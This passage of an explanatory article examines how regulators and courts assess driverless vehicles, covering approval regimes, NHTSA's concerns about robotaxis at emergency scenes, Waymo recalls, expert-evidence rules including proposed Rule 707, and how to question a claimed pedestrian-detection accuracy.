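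The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles requires approval before a vehicle goes on the market. A national authority examines the manufacturer's documents, audits its safety management and has the vehicle tested. The regulation suggests a target of at most one death in ten million hours of operation. At an average of 25 mph (40 km/h), that is one death in 250 million miles, and a company would need to drive about 750 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its vehicles meet the target. No new system could have driven that far, so the authority has to rely heavily on the manufacturer's argument and on tests of selected situations.

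Countries have also agreed on a global framework through a United Nations body, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations. The framework combines a safety case, audits, testing and monitoring of vehicles in use. In his speech *SAE ATS Keynote*, NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, called it a starting point but too vague for American law, which requires objective standards. He said he thought the Europeans had already adopted it.

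Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also requires authorisation before use. Its safety principles must aim for cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That benchmark is stricter than the average driver but harder to measure. The government plans to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027, with permits for pilot services before then.

Approval makes a company gather its evidence before the public is exposed to the risk, while recalls can address failures that nobody predicted. Neither works well alone for software that changes every few months, because an approval is based on an earlier version unless the authority also reviews updates, and a recall depends on someone noticing the failure.

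### Emergency scenes and the "edge case" defence

NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless cars on 8 July that it had found a clear pattern of cars interfering with police and other first responders. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The agency called this a "functional insufficiency" and wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'"

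The letter named no company or incident, but Axios (2026) reports that a Waymo car had blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. In late May, another Waymo car partly blocked fire engines heading to a burning apartment building in Dallas, according to local reports cited in CNA's *Companies must address self-driving car interference with emergency vehicles, US says*.

Morrison used ISO 21448's term, though he didn't mention the standard. If emergency scenes are foreseeable, a developer has to count them among the known scenarios and make them acceptably safe, rather than treat them as surprises to deal with when they come up.

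The classification could also matter legally. In a 1975 case about General Motors truck wheels, a federal appeals court held that a vehicle has a defect if it has a significant number of failures in normal operation. A company might argue that a few failures in freak situations don't meet that test, but the argument is much weaker if driving past a fire engine is part of normal operation.

Fleet size also changes what counts as rare. Suppose a car meets an active emergency scene once every 20,000 miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet one about every 20 months, but a fleet that drives four million miles a week would meet 200 a week.

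Developers could still fairly reply that their training data contains few such scenes, which would make them edge cases by Koopman's definition, however common they are on the road. That shortage would explain a failure but not excuse it, because the company could have staged the scenes or restricted where its cars drive. "Emergency scene" is also a broad category, and a car that handles a parked ambulance perfectly may never have encountered a fire hose lying across the road. The letter gives no counts, so it doesn't show how often cars fail at such scenes or which kinds cause the most trouble.

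Developers have said little in public, and Waymo declined to comment to Axios. On 30 July, Morrison said that many developers had responded very positively, including with a recall, and that NHTSA had started meeting companies to discuss their plans. He didn't name the companies or describe the plans.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles twice at the end of November, once over closed freeway lanes and once over police hand signals. The hand-signal recall concerns a crash on 8 May, described in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. An officer directing traffic signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

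The car had evidently recognised the signal, so a test of whether it could detect hand signals might have counted this as a success. But it wrongly treated the order as ending once the officer was out of view. Waymo began installing a repair in mid-September, and the recall became public more than six months after the crash. The delay was partly due to discussions with NHTSA about how robotaxis should handle officers directing traffic, which suggests that the agency had no ready standard.

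The other recall covers 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. Waymo's remedy for now is to keep its cars off freeways, which does not fix the software's weakness.

Morrison acknowledged in his speech that it isn't fair to play "whack-a-mole" with enforcement without telling companies what the agency expects. NHTSA is now working with the industry and SAE, an engineering standards body, to develop tests of driving competence. The project has $5 million over three years, and Morrison wants competency standards within the first year.

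American law makes it hard for such standards to cover unfamiliar situations. The standards have to be objective and repeatable, so developers will know the tests in advance and can prepare for them. A test could establish that a car obeys an officer's stop signal on a track, even when a van passes between them, but not that it will cope with a scene its engineers never considered. NHTSA might partly solve this by publishing rules for constructing scenes and choosing one at random on the day. An opinion piece, Streetsblog USA's *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026), proposes that manufacturers also demonstrate what a car does when its confidence drops. That would test the fallback, which has to work whatever the unfamiliar object is, but it would not help with a car that is confident and wrong.

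### How judges screen expert evidence

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert witnesses. The side that calls an expert must show the judge that four things are more likely than not:

1. The expert's knowledge will help the jury or judge decide the facts.
2. The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
3. It comes from reliable principles and methods.
4. It applies them reliably to the facts of the case.

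In *Daubert* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges consider whether anyone has tested an expert's method, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often it is wrong, whether standards control its use and whether the field accepts it. The judge decides only whether the jury may hear the evidence, not whether the expert is right.

A brittle system is most likely to cause problems under the fourth condition. Even if a detector has an excellent error rate on a large, well-designed test, an expert who relies on that rate still has to show that it applies to the light, weather and road layout of the crash. *Artificial Intelligence as Evidence* (Grimm, Grossman and Cormack, 2021) makes a similar distinction, using "validity" for how accurately a system does what it is designed to do and "reliability" for how consistently it gives accurate results in the same or substantially similar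 circumstances. In AAA's tests, the Honda Accord's daytime results were consistent and accurate, but they were not evidence of how it would perform at night.

Baker and Hobart give judges similar advice in the 2025 *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*. Judges should ask whether a model is being used for the purpose it was designed for, and whether whoever decides the facts understands its limitations. Even as case law develops, courts will need to examine each system against specific facts and conditions rather than rely on precedent alone. Baker and Hobart also note that the algorithm someone uses today may differ from the one they use tomorrow. A ruling that accepts one version of a driving system therefore settles little about the next. The 2023 guide also suggests asking whether the AI is as accurate in the real world as it was in testing.

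### The proposed rule on AI evidence

Rule 702 covers expert testimony, but a party can sometimes offer a computer's conclusion without an expert. Suppose a robotaxi company offers the car's log, which records no pedestrian in the lane, as proof that nobody was there. Rule 702 applies if an engineer interprets the log as an expert, but it may not apply if a clerk only certifies that the printout is genuine, even though the log contains a neural network's classification of what was on the road.

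Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying the same four conditions to the output itself. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) includes a revised draft from the committee of judges and lawyers developing the rule. The side offering the evidence would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

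The drafters' explanatory note comes close to covering accuracy by context. It advises judges to consider whether the training data is "sufficiently representative" to give an accurate output for the population involved in the case, and whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances "sufficiently similar to the case at hand". Judges should also consider what records the system keeps, whether someone can reproduce the output, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to the system.

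The word "population" fits face recognition or medical diagnosis better than driving, where the training data must also represent lighting, weather and road layouts. The drafters let the judge decide how much similarity is enough. In the IIHS tests, the Mazda's response to clothing changed with the street lighting, so even two tests on the same dark track may not be interchangeable.

The note also says judges should usually find that a process nobody can explain has not been shown to be reliable, which would probably apply to many end-to-end driving networks. An expert can overcome this by describing how the system was trained and presenting studies that show a low error rate. This exception is sensible only if the studies cover circumstances similar to those in the case. Otherwise, a court could find a system reliable because of its low average error rate, even with no explanation of how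 it works and no data from similar circumstances.

The rule may never take effect. The committee released its first draft for comment in August 2025 and revised it in May 2026, but decided to consult technical experts before going further. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated then that any version was more than three years away. The experts met the committee on 15 October and struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that by early November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project.

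The US Department of Justice argues that existing rules are sufficient, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, objected that the first draft could make it harder to use routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage. On the other side, the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties are already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

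The delay probably matters less than it seems in a case about a serious robotaxi crash, because both sides will normally call experts and Rule 702 will apply to their testimony anyway. The draft note has no legal force, but a lawyer can already ask an expert the questions in it.

### Questioning "99 per cent accurate at detecting pedestrians"

Suppose a robotaxi hits a road worker in reflective clothing at dusk, beside a lane closed for roadworks. The company's engineer testifies that the system is 99 per cent accurate at detecting pedestrians. The table lists questions that a judge, regulator or opposing lawyer could ask.

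| Question | An answer that supports the claim here | An answer that does not |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a detection? | The system found the person in time to stop and kept track of them | It was right in 99% of video frames |
| Which pedestrians were in the test? | Workers in reflective clothing, at dusk, in roadworks | A general test set, mostly filmed by day |
| How many cases were like this one? | 300 independent cases with no misses | 40 cases with no misses |
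| Which system did the company test? | The same software version and sensors as in the crash | The version released a month later |
| Had the developers used the test cases before? | No, the cases came from new sites after training ended | Yes, to choose between versions |
| How did the company find misses? | People reviewed recordings, including uneventful ones | The software reported its own misses |
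| Who can check the result? | Outside experts can rerun the test | Only the company has the data |

The first question matters because a system that detects pedestrians in 99 per cent of frames might lose each pedestrian for one frame in a hundred, which tracking can usually bridge, or it might miss one pedestrian in a hundred completely.

The number of similar cases matters just as much. Suppose the test included 50,000 pedestrians, 40 of them in roadworks at dusk. An accuracy of 99 per cent allows 500 misses, so the system could have missed all 40. Even if it detected all 40, the company could claim with 95 per cent confidence only that it detects at least about 93 per cent of pedestrians in that context. To claim 99 per cent, it would need about 300 such cases without a miss.

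Many companies won't have 300 independent cases that match the crash so closely. A company's expert might instead argue from related evidence that a system which detects people equally well by day and at dusk, and equally well inside and outside roadworks, should also cope with roadworks at dusk. This is reasonable, particularly if lidar did most of the detecting, since it supplies its own light. But the interaction between clothing and lighting in the IIHS tests shows how the argument can fail. The company could strengthen it by running the car past dummies in reflective clothing at dusk, at several sites laid out like the one in the crash. Without such tests, a judge could reasonably let the engineer describe the general test but not present 99 per cent as the accuracy at the scene.

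Even if a well-supported figure shows that the car detects 99 per cent of pedestrians, the chance that it detected this worker, whom it hit, may be far lower. Suppose the car hits a tenth of the pedestrians it fails to detect, but only one in 100,000 of those it detects. Out of a million pedestrians, it fails to detect 10,000 and hits 1,000 of them. It detects the other 990,000 and hits about ten. It therefore failed to detect about 99 per cent of the people it hit.

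The car's log and raw sensor recordings are much better evidence of what happened in this crash. If they show that the software detected the worker in time but drove on, as Waymo's car did after detecting the flooded road, the fault lies in prediction or planning, and the company can't use the detector's accuracy as a defence.
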